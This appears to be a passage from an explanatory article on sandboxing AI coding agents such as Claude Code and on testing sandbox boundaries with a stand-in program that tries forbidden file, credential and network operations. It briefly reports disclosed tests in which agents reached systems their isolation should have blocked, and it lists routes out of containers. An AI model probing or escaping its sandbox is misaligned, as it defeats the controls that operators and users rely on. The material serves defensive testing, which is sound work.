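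Settings matter as much as design. On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox relies on packages that the user may have to install, and one of its filters, which blocks a type of connection between programs on the same machine, is optional. Two people who say they use the sandbox may therefore have different restrictions in place. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed tests in 2026 in which agents reached outside systems that their isolation should have blocked.

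### Testing the boundary itself

A tester can check a boundary without having to deceive a model. The tester assumes that the attacker fully controls the model and replaces it with a short program that attempts each forbidden operation directly. The program might try to change a file outside the project, read a decoy password and connect to a domain that isn't on the list. According to Anthropic, attempts to look up a domain or connect directly to another machine should fail in a container (an isolated environment for running software) with networking off. The tester should also confirm that permitted operations work, since a connection may fail only because the network is down.

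Testing a sandbox is a much narrower task than testing for every deceptive input. A hostile instruction can take endless forms, and a model may respond differently each time. A sandbox applies the same rule to a connection whatever text prompted it, so one well-designed check covers every comment that would lead to that connection, however it is worded. The tester has to list the routes out of the sandbox, such as files, network connections and links to other programs, rather than the sentences that might persuade an agent to use them.

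The list of routes can still be incomplete. Containers share the core of the operating system with the machine they run on, so a flaw there can open a route that no tester thought of. Dijkstra's warning that testing can't prove the absence of bugs applies here too, but security engineers have decades of experience with such flaws, and a fix usually closes a route for every attack that used it.

Anthropic treats isolation as the real security boundary, so each user's machine needs its own check that the isolation works. A basic check takes only seconds, so Claude Code could try a forbidden connection from Mara's laptop at the start of each session and refuse to work unattended if it succeeds.
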